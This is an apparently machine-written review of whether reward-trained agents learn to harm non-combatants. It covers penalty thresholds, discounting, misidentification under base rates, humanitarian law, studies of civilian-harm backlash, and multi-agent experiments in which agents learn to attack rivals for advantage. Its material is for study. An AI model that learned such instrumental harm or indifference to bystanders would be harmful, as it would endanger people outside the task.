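# Do Learned Agents Come to Harm Non-Combatants in Conflict and in Crowds?

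## What does the question ask, and what would answer it?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in some setting, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts so that actions leading to higher scores become more likely. Researchers have used the method to build agents that play Go, poker and StarCraft II, and they now apply it to drones and other machines that face opponents. People who have no part in the contest are often present too. The question is whether agents trained this way end up harming them.

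Answering the question requires evidence that training led the agent to harm bystanders, meaning people who are neither its targets nor its opponents. An agent that acts at random will also hit bystanders, so a count of injuries at the end of training is little evidence by itself. Researchers need to compare the trained agent with the same agent before training, an agent trained on a different score, or a simple hand-written rule, in the same setting and with the same number of people in reach. They also need to find out why the harm occurred, because a fault in the score, a fault in recognition and a bad order need different fixes.

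### Learning from reward

Suppose a simulated robot has to carry a message to a gate, and a crowd stands on the direct path. The *state* of the simulation here is the positions of the robot, the gate and every person at a given moment. The robot takes an *action*, such as a step forward or to the left. The simulation then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is 10 points for reaching the gate and 0 for every other step. The robot's *policy* is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and training changes the policy to collect as much reward over time as possible. Ding's Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward function and a discount factor.

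The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) explains that this gives near rewards priority over distant ones and keeps the total finite. If γ is 0.9, a direct path through the crowd that reaches a 10-point reward at t = 2 is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 points, while a detour around the crowd that reaches it at t = 5 is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. Training therefore favours the path through the crowd. The people appear in the state, but no term in the reward depends on what happens to them. A large enough negative reward for each person struck would reverse the choice.

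Nobody programmed this robot to drive into people. According to Ding, the central idea of the field is to specify an agent's goal and leave its behavior open, and a simple reward can produce a highly complicated strategy. Leaving the behavior open makes the method useful, but it also means the result can surprise the designer.

### Opponents that learn

The messenger's problem changes when a second robot, the interceptor, is rewarded for stopping it. As the messenger learns the direct path, the interceptor learns to wait there, and the messenger's best route changes although the gate and the crowd have not moved. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), describes it with two agents, A and B. Each time A updates its policy, B's best response shifts, so the same action in the same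 observed state can have a different result for B. The problem gets worse the less information the agents have about one another's policies, and *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that teammates cause it as well as opponents. Having several agents also changes what counts as a best policy. Ding writes that the goal may then be a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

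Opponents commonly come from self-play, in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a practical procedure in which one agent's policy stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. An agent trained this way is known to overfit to one opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, so developers draw opponents from a stored pool of past policies and choose the harder ones more often.

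A measured injury rate describes how an agent behaves against particular opponents, and it may change when the opponents do. Self-play also supplies no bystanders, so a designer has to add the crowd to the simulation, decide how people in it move, and decide whether injuring them changes anybody's score. In a two-sided game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, an injury to a third party counts toward neither side's score unless the designer includes it.

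### Whom the law of war protects

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has three rules that bear directly on bystanders in armed conflict. *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* (Henckaerts, 2005) gives their wording as established by a study of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote this law.

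*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants at all times and to direct attacks only against combatants. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, points out that this rule is customary law and so binds every state, whichever treaties it has joined. *Proportionality* forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker could expect when deciding, so an attack can be unlawful even if it happens to hurt nobody. *Precautions in attack* require constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep incidental harm low, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

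"Non-combatant" here means anyone in three groups who are protected from attack. Civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Medical personnel assigned only to medical duties lose their protection only if they commit harmful acts outside their humanitarian role. People *hors de combat* (out of the fight) are protected provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. They are people who are in the enemy's power, who are defenceless because of wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, or who clearly express an intention to surrender. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the attacker to treat that person as one.

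A civilian's protection can thus begin or end within seconds, and sometimes it depends on motive. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he steals them for personal gain, but if he does it to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and is a lawful target for as long as that lasts. The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce such judgements to numerical values in a weapon's target profile, the generalised description that triggers a strike.

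A simulation avoids the difficulty of telling civilians from fighters, because its designers label each figure as one or the other. This makes harm easy to count but removes the part of the task that worries the ICRC most. An agent that behaves well in the simulation has shown that it can spare civilians once someone else has identified them. A count of simulated casualties is also not a count of violations. The ICRC accepts that incidental harm to civilians can be lawful if it is not excessive and the attacker took all feasible precautions. In the ICRC's reading, commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement when a machine selects the target.

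### Four routes to harm

The messenger robot that drives through the crowd shows *harm by indifference*, because nothing in its objective counts against hitting people and they happen to be in the way. If the robot instead learned to knock people over because their fallen bodies slow down the interceptor behind it, that would be *instrumental harm*, since the injury itself helps the robot reach its goal. A penalty for each injury would tend to reduce both kinds, so a drop in injuries wouldn't show which kind was present. One way to distinguish them is to move the crowd out of the robot's path. An indifferent robot will then stop hitting people, whereas a robot that benefits from the injuries will take extra time to go after them. Another way is to change the simulation so that fallen people no longer slow the interceptor, then retrain the robot. If the attacks fade, the advantage was causing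 them.

*Misidentification* is harm caused when the agent mistakes a non-combatant for a legitimate target. The ICRC gives two examples. A weapon set to strike utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers may hit trucks of the same shape driven by fleeing civilians, and the movements of a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands may look similar in sensor data to those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Researchers can test for misidentification by replacing the system's classification of each person with the correct one and rerunning the scenario, since any harm that disappears was caused by the classification. This is easy when a separate component does the recognising. When a single network handles both perception and action, there is no separate classification to replace, so researchers have to retrain the agent with the correct labels among its observations.

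An agent that loses no reward for hitting civilians has no incentive to learn to tell them from fighters, so its indifference can look like misidentification. If it still hits civilians after researchers have given it labels that identify them and let it train with those labels, better cameras will not solve the problem.

The fourth route is *steering*, in which a person directs or manipulates the machine into causing harm. An operator may mark a crowded square as the target area, or an opponent may exploit the machine. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding sensors or navigation false signals) and other deceptive countermeasures among the dangers of using autonomous weapons in war. To detect steering, researchers hold the policy fixed and vary the instruction or the opponent's conduct. If civilians are harmed under one order but not another, the order explains much of the harm. Steering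 often works through another route, as when an opponent paints a military truck to look like an ambulance and the weapon later fires on real ambulances. To separate the two routes, experimenters have to change one factor at a time, which is rarely possible for incidents in real wars.

### Three kinds of system

Public debate tends to treat military AI as one thing. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Defense Llama (a language model for command work), Lavender (an Israeli command system) and the Lancet (a Russian drone that crashes into its targets) under a single heading. This grouping is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to decide which systems regulators should inspect, but it is much too coarse for studying what a system has learned.

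An agent trained on reward, like the messenger robot, learns from the consequences of its own actions, while a recognition model learns to match the labels people have given to images. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025), which is about guiding instruments through blood vessels, makes the same distinction between learning from labelled data and learning by trial and error. A recognition model on its own takes no actions and pursues no goal over time, so it cannot discover that hurting bystanders is useful. It can still be wrong about who they are, and such models are prone to fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

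A language-model agent is a language model that receives a role, a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, and chooses among those actions. Its choices reflect the text it learned from, its developer's later training and the wording of the scenario. It has usually never practised the conflict in question, so an order to strike a town doesn't show that it learned by trial and error that such strikes win.

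A result about one kind of system is therefore weak evidence about another on its own. The forest-to-desert error is evidence about misidentification, but it doesn't show whether a reward-trained agent would learn to attack civilians. Similarly, a ruthless game-playing agent is a poor guide to what a language model would advise a general. The kinds do overlap in practice, since a drone may pass a recognition model's output to a policy trained on reward, and developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. But anyone applying a finding from one kind to another has to show that the same mechanism operates in both, for instance that both systems gained reward from the same sort of harm.

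A weapon can be autonomous without having learned its behaviour. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, identify and select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It notes that the people who deploy one will not necessarily know its exact targets or the time and place of the strike. The ICRC uses a similar definition, which includes landmines. Mines do not learn, yet they have injured a great many civilians, so the record of autonomous weapons is not by itself evidence about learned agents.

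### Opponents and crowds at once

A setting is contested when opponents act to defeat the agent, and population-dense when many bystanders are within reach of its actions. A hunt for submarines in the open ocean is contested, because an adversary searches for the system's weak points, but there are almost no civilians nearby. A railway station at rush hour is dense but not contested. A cleaning robot there has to predict the movements of commuters who have their own purposes, but they are not trying to make it fail.

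When both conditions hold, an opponent can exploit the bystanders. The law has rules against this. Parties must, as far as feasible, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and the use of human shields is unlawful. *Additional Protocol I* forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning civilian status, and provides that one side's breach does not release the other from its duties towards civilians. States probably would not have agreed to these rules if the tactics had no military appeal. An adaptive opponent in a simulation could find the same tactics. If an agent holds its fire near civilians, the opponent has a reason to stand among them, and the agent then wins less often because of its restraint. The opponent also has a reason to make its fighters look like people the agent is meant to spare, which makes recognition harder.

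The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflict in 2019* (2019) describes urban battlefields where civilians mix with combatants and civilian buildings stand close to military objectives. The ICRC's later position paper adds that enemy interference makes autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime, and that circumstances in or near cities are especially likely to change after a commander activates a weapon and before it strikes. Field experience offers limited guidance because militaries have mostly used such weapons where there are no civilians.

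Testing agents separately in conflict and in crowds does not show how they behave when the two are combined. An agent trained among commuters has not encountered people who pretend to be harmless, while an arena with only opponents contains no one the agent should spare. A test of the combined case needs bystanders and an opponent that can adapt and exploit their presence.

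## When does harming bystanders pay for an agent?

An agent gains by harming bystanders when sparing them would reduce its reward more than harming them would.

Suppose an agent has to disable a vehicle in a public square. If it acts now, it may hurt bystanders, but it succeeds with probability 0.9. If it waits until people have left, the vehicle may drive away first, and the probability falls to 0.7. Success earns 100 points and failure earns nothing, so acting now earns 90 points on average and waiting earns 70. The agent gets no points for hurting people, but it earns 20 fewer points on average if it waits. If training finds the policy with the highest average reward, the agent will act now whenever the expected penalty for the harm is below 20 points.

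### The size and form of the penalty

If injuring bystanders carries no penalty, the agent acts immediately, however crowded the area is. Its score would be the same whether the action injured nobody in an empty square or fifty people in a full one, so any harm it does to them is through indifference.

Now suppose the agent loses 5 points for each person it harms. This amount is the cost weight, written λ. If the agent expects to harm three people, acting now brings 90 − 15 = 75 points, which still beats waiting. If it expects to harm five, acting brings only 65, so it waits. The options tie at four people, and in general the agent acts now when

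expected number of people harmed < (0.9 − 0.7) × 100 / λ.

A designer who wants the agent to wait rather than harm one person needs a λ above 20. If success were worth 1,000 points, λ would have to exceed 200. λ alone is therefore a poor measure of how strict a penalty is, because its effect depends on how much reward the agent gives up by waiting.

The rule is based on expected harm, so a large crowd at low risk may not stop the agent. If 40 people are in the square and each has a 5% chance of injury, the expected number of injuries is two, and the agent acts. Across 100 such missions, it would injure about 200 people while following its policy.

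If the agent instead loses a flat 15 points for any incident that injures someone, however many people it injures, acting now always brings at least 75 points, so the agent acts whether one person is present or a thousand. Raising the flat penalty to 25 would make it wait whenever the chance of injuring anyone is above 80%. But once one injury is certain, further injuries add nothing to the penalty, so the agent still has no reason to choose the less harmful of two ways of acting.

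When harming people helps the agent succeed, a penalty deters the harm only if it exceeds the benefit. Suppose each injury raised the chance of success by one percentage point, perhaps because the confusion kept the vehicle from leaving. Each injury would then be worth 1 point to the agent. With λ at 0.5, the agent would still gain half a point per injury, so it would have a reason to seek people out. The same λ would lead an indifferent agent to avoid people whenever a harmless route was equally good, because any positive penalty gives such an agent some reason to be careful.

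### Shared and delayed penalties

Suppose ten agents work as a team, each with its own square and its own vehicle. Each keeps the full reward for its own mission, but the team splits the penalty of 5 points per person harmed equally. An agent now loses only half a point for each person it harms, so its threshold rises from 4 people to 40.

The agents can all end up worse off as a result. If each expects to harm 39 people, acting now gains an agent 20 points and adds 19.5 to its own share of the penalty, so it acts. When all ten do this, they harm 390 people and the team loses 1,950 points, or 195 per agent. Each finishes with −105 points instead of the 70 it would have had if all had waited. No agent can avoid this loss by waiting alone, because it would still bear its share of the penalty for the harm the other nine cause.

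Delay also weakens a penalty. Suppose the designer sets no penalty, but the relatives of injured people retaliate 100 steps later, and the agent loses 5 points per person harmed. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full size, so the agent acts as if it lost 1.83 points per person, and its threshold is about 11 people. With a discount factor of 0.95, the same loss counts for about 0.6%, and the threshold is about 676.

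Real retaliation may take far longer than 100 steps. An agent that makes one decision a minute takes 10,080 steps in a week. At a discount factor of 0.99, a loss a week away has practically no weight, and even at 0.9999 it keeps only about 36% of its weight. These figures also assume the agent has learned that the harm leads to retaliation, which is hard when thousands of other actions come in between.

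Discounting also makes waiting less attractive, as it did with the messenger robot's detour. If the people take ten steps to leave, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of waiting from 70 points to about 63. With an immediate penalty of 5 points per person, this raises the threshold from 4 people to slightly more than 5. A discount factor of 0.95 raises it to nearly 10. A developer who lowers the discount factor to speed up training could therefore make the agent more dangerous to bystanders without changing the penalty.

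### Mistaken identity in a crowd

The agent in the square had information on who was a bystander, but in a contested environment it may have to infer this. Recognition errors do more harm in crowds, even when the recognition system is no less accurate.

Suppose a system scans 10,000 people, flags 90% of the combatants among them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 1% of the crowd are combatants, the system flags 90 of the 100 combatants and 495 of the 9,900 others, so about 85% of the people it flags are non-combatants. If 30% of the crowd are combatants, it flags 2,700 combatants and 350 others, so about 11% of the people it flags are non-combatants. To match that share in the first crowd, the system would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.12%.

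Density has this effect because false alarms grow with the number of bystanders while the number of combatants stays the same. With 100 combatants among 900 bystanders, the system finds 90 combatants and makes 45 false alarms. With 9,900 bystanders, it still finds 90 combatants but makes 495 false alarms.

A share of 1% is plausible. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, a study of the second Chechen war, Lyall (2009) puts the number of active insurgents in 2005 at 500 to 750. The capital, Groznyy, had an estimated 67,000 inhabitants in 2000. Even if all the insurgents had been in the capital, they would have made up only about 1% of the people there. An American soldier in Iraq, quoted by Condra and Shapiro in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), described the difficulty of telling insurgents from civilians: "The hardest part is picking out the bad guys."

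A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. If the system then had to flag a person on both checks, it would flag 81 of the 100 combatants and about 25 of the 9,900 others, so non-combatants would make up about 23% of those flagged instead of 85%. According to Condra and Shapiro, Coalition forces in Iraq generally required two independent sources before a raid. Checking twice with the same camera would protect non-combatants much less, because whatever made a farmer look armed the first time would probably do so again.

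These base rates also affect what an agent learns from a penalty. Suppose it gains 10 points for hitting a combatant and loses 5 for hitting anyone else. On average, it gains about 8.3 points for striking a flagged person where 30% of the crowd are combatants, but loses about 2.7 where 1% are. An agent trained in the first crowd learns to strike whoever the recognition system flags. If it then works in the second crowd and cannot tell that the proportions have changed, it will keep doing so, and most of its victims will be non-combatants. This happens even though its reward penalized that harm and its recognition system is as accurate as before, because the training crowd had a much higher share of combatants.

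### Harm as an external cost

In economics, an externality is a harm that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, trace externalities to agents that benefit from an action without paying appropriately for the harm it does to others. Their standard examples are pollution, overfishing and traffic. They see many of the AI safety literature's stories of collateral damage as variations on the tragedy of the commons, in which each party gains by overusing something and all of them lose. The ten agents that split their penalty are in that position, while the people in the squares have no part in the decision.

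One remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge that an authority sets for each unit of harm, such as the cost weight λ. Ng and colleagues note that the authority needs enough information to set the charge accurately and enough power to enforce it. They describe cap-and-trade as an alternative, in which the authority limits total harm by issuing a fixed number of permits that agents can trade. In theory, if the authority allocates every permit and trading costs nothing, the agents reach an outcome in which none of them can do better without another doing worse. This may be a sensible way to divide up pollution, but applied to injuries it would let agents buy the right to hurt people who have no part in the trade.

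Ng and colleagues also describe the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which every party reports how much it values each outcome and the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total. Under the payment rule they favour, each party pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total for the others. Suppose somebody reports, on the crowd's behalf, a loss of 5 points for each person the agent expects to harm. If the agent expects to harm three people, acting is worth 90 − 15 = 75 points in total and waiting is worth 70, so the mechanism lets the agent act and charges it 15. If it expects to harm five, acting is worth 90 − 25 = 65, so the mechanism chooses waiting.

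The threshold is again four people, but the payments are odd. The agent's 15 points go to the mechanism, so the three injured people receive nothing. When five people are at risk and the agent waits, the rule charges the crowd the 20 points that the agent lost because the crowd was there. The formula treats a lost mission and an injured person as the same kind of loss. A designer could exempt the crowd from paying and charge only the agent for harm, but this amounts to setting λ, which still requires somebody to decide what an injury is worth.

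Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, tested whether a payment changes what a learning agent does. In the simulation, an agent moves along a line towards a goal. It can take a fast action that causes heavy pollution, a slow one with moderate emissions, or a detour that is worse for the agent but reduces the pollution already there. The agent's own reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly. The pollution lowers the reward of a second party, the principal, which can pay the agent but cannot choose its actions.

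The agent learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each state. It usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another at random. Without payments, it overwhelmingly chose the fast action and pollution accumulated. When the principal paid a fixed subsidy for the detour, the agent took the detour more often early in each run. Average pollution at the end fell, and the combined reward of agent and principal rose. Helou plots these results but gives no effect sizes in the text.

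This is direct evidence that changing the reward can change whether a learned agent harms an outsider. It comes from one small simulation with a single learner and no opponent, and Helou set the subsidy to offset what the agent loses by taking the detour. In the paper's theory, the smallest subsidy that makes an action worthwhile is the value of the agent's best available action minus the value of the action being subsidized. For the agent in the square, this is 90 − 70 = 20 points. A slightly larger subsidy for waiting would protect a crowd of any size. But Helou's subsidy was the same in every state, and such a subsidy would also reward the agent for waiting when the square was empty. Its success rate would then fall from 90% to 70%, and no one would be safer.

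A principal that does not know the right payment can find it by offering different amounts and watching what the agent does. Helou proves that this eventually comes close to the best combined result if the agent learns well and keeps visiting every state often enough. The agent goes on causing harm until the principal finds the right amount, which is tolerable in a simulator but not in a real public square.

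### Does harming civilians pay in war?

In a real conflict, harming civilians may put an agent's side at a disadvantage even if the agent's reward includes no penalty for it. Survivors may join the enemy or stop giving information to the side that hurt them. An agent could learn restraint from such a backlash if its simulator modelled how the population responds. The main political science studies disagree about whether the backlash occurs.

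Kalyvas, in *A Logic of Indiscriminate Violence* (2006), argues that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive in civil wars, and asks why it is so common. Violence is indiscriminate when it targets a population without a credible effort to separate fighters from civilians. He reasons that people have no incentive to obey an army that may kill them whether they obey or not. Joining the insurgents may even be safer than staying out. Selective violence avoids this problem but requires information about who has done what, which armies often lack. Lyall notes that Kalyvas's review cites at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which collective violence provoked more insurgent attacks.

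A long list of cases can still mislead. Lyall objects that the evidence relies heavily on the testimony of victims who became insurgents, while people who considered joining and decided against it go unrecorded. His example is Liakhovo, a Russian village that German troops razed during the Second World War. The number of partisan bands in the region later rose from 39 to 74. The historian Alexander Hill concluded that existing bands had split because German violence made large groups too dangerous, so the increase need not indicate a backlash.

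Lyall therefore studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005, because chance more or less decided which of several similar villages was hit. One base, which fired 71% of the strikes, followed a doctrine of shelling at random times without evidence of enemy movement. He attributes the rest mainly to drunken soldiers and accidents. Together, the strikes killed at least 265 people. He matched each shelled village with an unshelled one on population, poverty, terrain, recent insurgent attacks and other factors, and counted insurgent attacks for 90 days before and after each strike.

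Attacks in the shelled villages fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50, while in the comparison villages they fell from 2.15 to 2.05. After subtracting the decline in the comparison villages, Lyall credits the shelling with a reduction of about 24%. He found no sign that the attacks had moved to neighbouring villages. He suggests that shelling disrupted the insurgents' supplies and turned villagers against fighters who could not protect them. He calls such violence morally abhorrent and a war crime, and warns against inferring a war's outcome from 90 days of data. Russia made no serious attempt to win the population over, so the study cannot show whether restraint would have reduced attacks more.

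Condra and Shapiro found the opposite in Iraq. They compared weekly records of civilian deaths and insurgent attacks in 104 districts from 2004 to 2009. They treat the exact number of civilians killed in fighting between the US-led Coalition and insurgents as partly a matter of chance, since whether a person is standing at a window when a stray round comes through it has little to do with anyone's strategy. The data give this assumption some support. The correlation between the number of attacks in a district one week and the number the next week was 0.95, while for civilians killed by the Coalition it was only 0.04.

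Insurgent attacks on Coalition forces rose after the Coalition killed more civilians, and fell after insurgents killed more civilians in their own attacks. The rise lasted between two and five weeks. In a comparison of districts with similar recent histories of violence, each civilian death caused by the Coalition was followed by 0.16 extra attacks per 100,000 residents the next week. For a typical incident, which killed two civilians, that is about 0.9 extra attacks in a district of average size. The main regression in the same article has the same sign but gives about 0.0027 attacks per death, roughly one-sixtieth as many. Condra and Shapiro caution that the two methods use different samples. The direction of the backlash is thus much better established than the size, which would be needed to include it as a penalty in a simulator.

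The findings from Chechnya and Iraq conflict partly because the insurgents drew their strength from different things. Condra and Shapiro argue that insurgents in Iraq had enough fighters but depended on civilians' silence. Giving the Coalition a tip was fairly safe, and one successful raid could weaken a group for weeks or months, so even a few angry residents who stopped giving tips could make a difference. They had no data on tips, which the military keeps secret, but the pattern of attacks fits their argument. Roadside bombings and direct gunfire, which an informer can easily expose, increased, but rocket and mortar fire from a distance did not. They note that insurgents in Afghanistan seemed to lack recruits more than secrecy, and that civilians there appeared less able to punish them.

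Location probably matters too. The backlash in Iraq came from the more urban districts, where many people can see what insurgents are doing and an informer is hard to identify. In the less urban districts, the estimated effect of Coalition killings was in the opposite direction, which is closer to Lyall's result from a sample of mostly villages. The Chechen study also compares villages that artillery hit with villages it missed, in a war where Russian forces were brutal almost everywhere, while the Iraqi study compares weeks with more and fewer accidental deaths.

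Research on Vietnam mostly supports Kalyvas. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, followed control of individual settlements over time and found that bombing civilians shifted control towards the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, compared places with nearly identical scores in an algorithm that the US military partly relied on to choose targets. The algorithm rounded its scores, so places on either side of a rounding threshold could receive different amounts of bombing. Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity. This is strong evidence because the rounding had nothing to do with how rebellious a place was.

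*Random or Retributive?* (2016), which returns to the Chechen wars, accepts that both random and retaliatory violence reduced insurgent activity in the short term in the places it hit. It questions whether these local drops are enough to show that the violence worked, and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to timing and location. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* finds studies on both sides of whether indiscriminate violence works, and no theory explaining when its coercive effects outweigh the backlash.

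A developer therefore cannot assume that an agent will learn restraint from the consequences of war. If a simulator reproduced the 90 days after a strike in Chechnya and rewarded an agent for fewer insurgent attacks, the agent could learn that shelling villages increases its reward. A simulator based on urban Iraq would include a backlash, but it would develop over weeks, and an agent with a low discount factor would ignore it.

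### When an opponent hides among civilians

In the square, with λ at 5, an opponent can make the agent wait by ensuring that it expects to harm five people if it acts. Waiting lowers the agent's chance of success from 90% to 70%. With λ at 25, one person is enough. Human shields would not work against an agent with no penalty, because it would act regardless. Critics of restraint can therefore argue that a stricter penalty makes shields more useful and could endanger more civilians than it spares.

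The argument is sound but incomplete, because fighters would still have a reason to hide in a crowd if the attacker faced no penalty for harming civilians. In the base-rate example, 100 combatants mix with 9,900 other people, and 495 of the 585 people the system flags are not combatants. An attacker that struck everyone flagged would waste most of its strikes.

An opponent can also exploit an agent's unrestrained force. Lyall describes insurgents who stage attacks in areas they do not fully control to provoke the state into overreacting against people who might otherwise have supported it. Evidence from Iraq suggests that insurgents gain from this, since attacks on the Coalition rose after it killed civilians. Condra and Shapiro conclude that accepting extra risk to spare civilians there was strategically advantageous as well as a moral obligation. If an opponent wants the agent to kill civilians,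 restraint removes the opponent's benefit from putting them in danger.

The Chechen findings weaken this reply. Villagers who blame fighters for drawing the shelling may force them out. Lyall cites wars in which communities petitioned insurgents to stop or formed militias against them. Harming civilians could then discourage fighters from hiding among them. But Lyall measured attacks, not where fighters hid, and he says a full test would need data on recruitment and movement that do not exist for Chechnya. Neither he nor Condra and Shapiro measured the use of human shields, so both sides base this part of the argument mostly on inference from incentives.

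A designer can protect bystanders and make it less useful to hide behind them by improving the agent's alternatives to acting at once, without reducing the penalty. The opponent in the square gains from a shield because waiting lowers the agent's chance of success by 20 percentage points. If better tracking raised the chance of success after waiting from 0.7 to 0.85, waiting would lower it by only 5 points. With λ still at 5, the agent would then wait whenever the expected number of people harmed by acting at once was greater than one.

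Dropping the penalty whenever the opponent seems to be using human shields would be a worse solution. The attacker would still have legal duties towards civilians. And if the agent's own classification decided whether the penalty applied, the agent could earn more reward by classifying an ordinary crowd as human shields, so training would push it towards that mistake.

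## Do trained agents learn to attack others unprompted?

In several simulations, agents that earned nothing for attacking learned to attack anyway when it removed a competitor. When attacking brought no advantage, they attacked less or learned not to attack. The calculations for the agent in the square assumed that training finds the policy with the highest average reward. The experiments below test whether agents discover a harmful policy by trial and error when the reward has no term for harm and nobody orders it. Most of the experiments include rivals but no bystanders, so they provide only limited evidence about non-combatants.

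### Removing a rival

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a small grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set time. The agents can also fire a beam in a straight line, and an agent that is hit twice disappears for a while. Hits don't change either agent's score, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself until the rival comes back.

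The researchers trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps and varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out. Agents fired often when apples were scarce or hit players stayed out for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful or hit players returned quickly. For comparison, an agent choosing at random among the game's eight actions would fire on one step in eight. The differences between settings appeared early in training, and if the firing rate changed after that, it nearly always rose.

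An invented example shows why both settings matter. Suppose each agent collects one apple every ten steps, and an attacker misses out on half an apple by spending five steps hitting its rival. If the rival then stays away for 25 steps and the attacker collects twice as fast, it gains 2.5 extra apples. If the rival returned after three steps, the attacker would gain only 0.3 apples, less than it lost by attacking. And if apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, the attacker would gain nothing from the rival's absence, however long it lasted.

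Leibo and colleagues in effect ran the retraining test for instrumental harm when they varied these settings, and the agents attacked less as the advantage of attacking shrank. Gathering is therefore good evidence that reward-trained agents can learn instrumental harm without being rewarded for the harm itself.

In the square, giving little weight to the future made the agent more dangerous, but in Gathering, agents that gave the future more weight were more aggressive, because an attacker loses apples at once and gains extra ones later. In the invented example, with a discount factor of 0.99, the attack gains the agent about 2.1 apples and loses it 0.5. At 0.8, it gains 0.16 and loses 0.34, so the agent would leave its rival alone. A developer therefore can't make agents safer in general by making them more or less patient, because the effect depends on whether the harm saves time or brings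 a reward later.

Larger neural networks also produced more aggressive agents in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves get more reward if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. Larger networks produced more cooperation in this game, because hunting together was the harder skill. So a more capable agent can learn more of the difficult strategies that increase its reward, and whether those strategies are violent depends on the game.

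Greed was only part of the incentive to attack. When the researchers matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones, most of the resulting social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither attacked. Attacking helps even against an aggressive opponent because the two agents take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples that a peaceful agent would never get.

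### Twelve agents and a shared resource

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents in a larger world where apples could run out permanently. An apple's chance of growing back in any step was 10% if more than four others remained nearby, 1% if only one or two did, and zero if none did. A single hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps, again with no direct effect on any agent's score.

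At first, the agents quickly learned not to tag each other, because tagging brought no benefit while apples were plentiful and took time they could have spent collecting. After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as at the start, when they moved at random. They then learned that tagging a rival to remove it from a nearly bare patch left more apples for themselves. They first did this when apples were very scarce, and gradually began doing it when apples were more abundant.

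The harvest grew as the violence increased, because some agents were always out of the game and the apples had time to recover. The total yield returned to slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the resource much less sustainably. A designer who watched only the total yield would have judged the attacks a success. Perolat and colleagues noticed the conflict because they separately measured how much of the time agents spent in the game.

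After 3,000 episodes, an agent did better by adopting a policy that tagged others, whatever the other agents did, so in equilibrium every agent would tag. But the average yield would have been highest with seven agents that did not tag.

In another version, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to drive the others out of a territory and harvest sustainably inside it. It collected more apples than the others, which depleted the rest of the map. When all twelve could fire and walls left each region with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. This advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but on a map with one richer region, the others never caught up. Being first brought no such advantage when there were no walls or when each region had several entrances.

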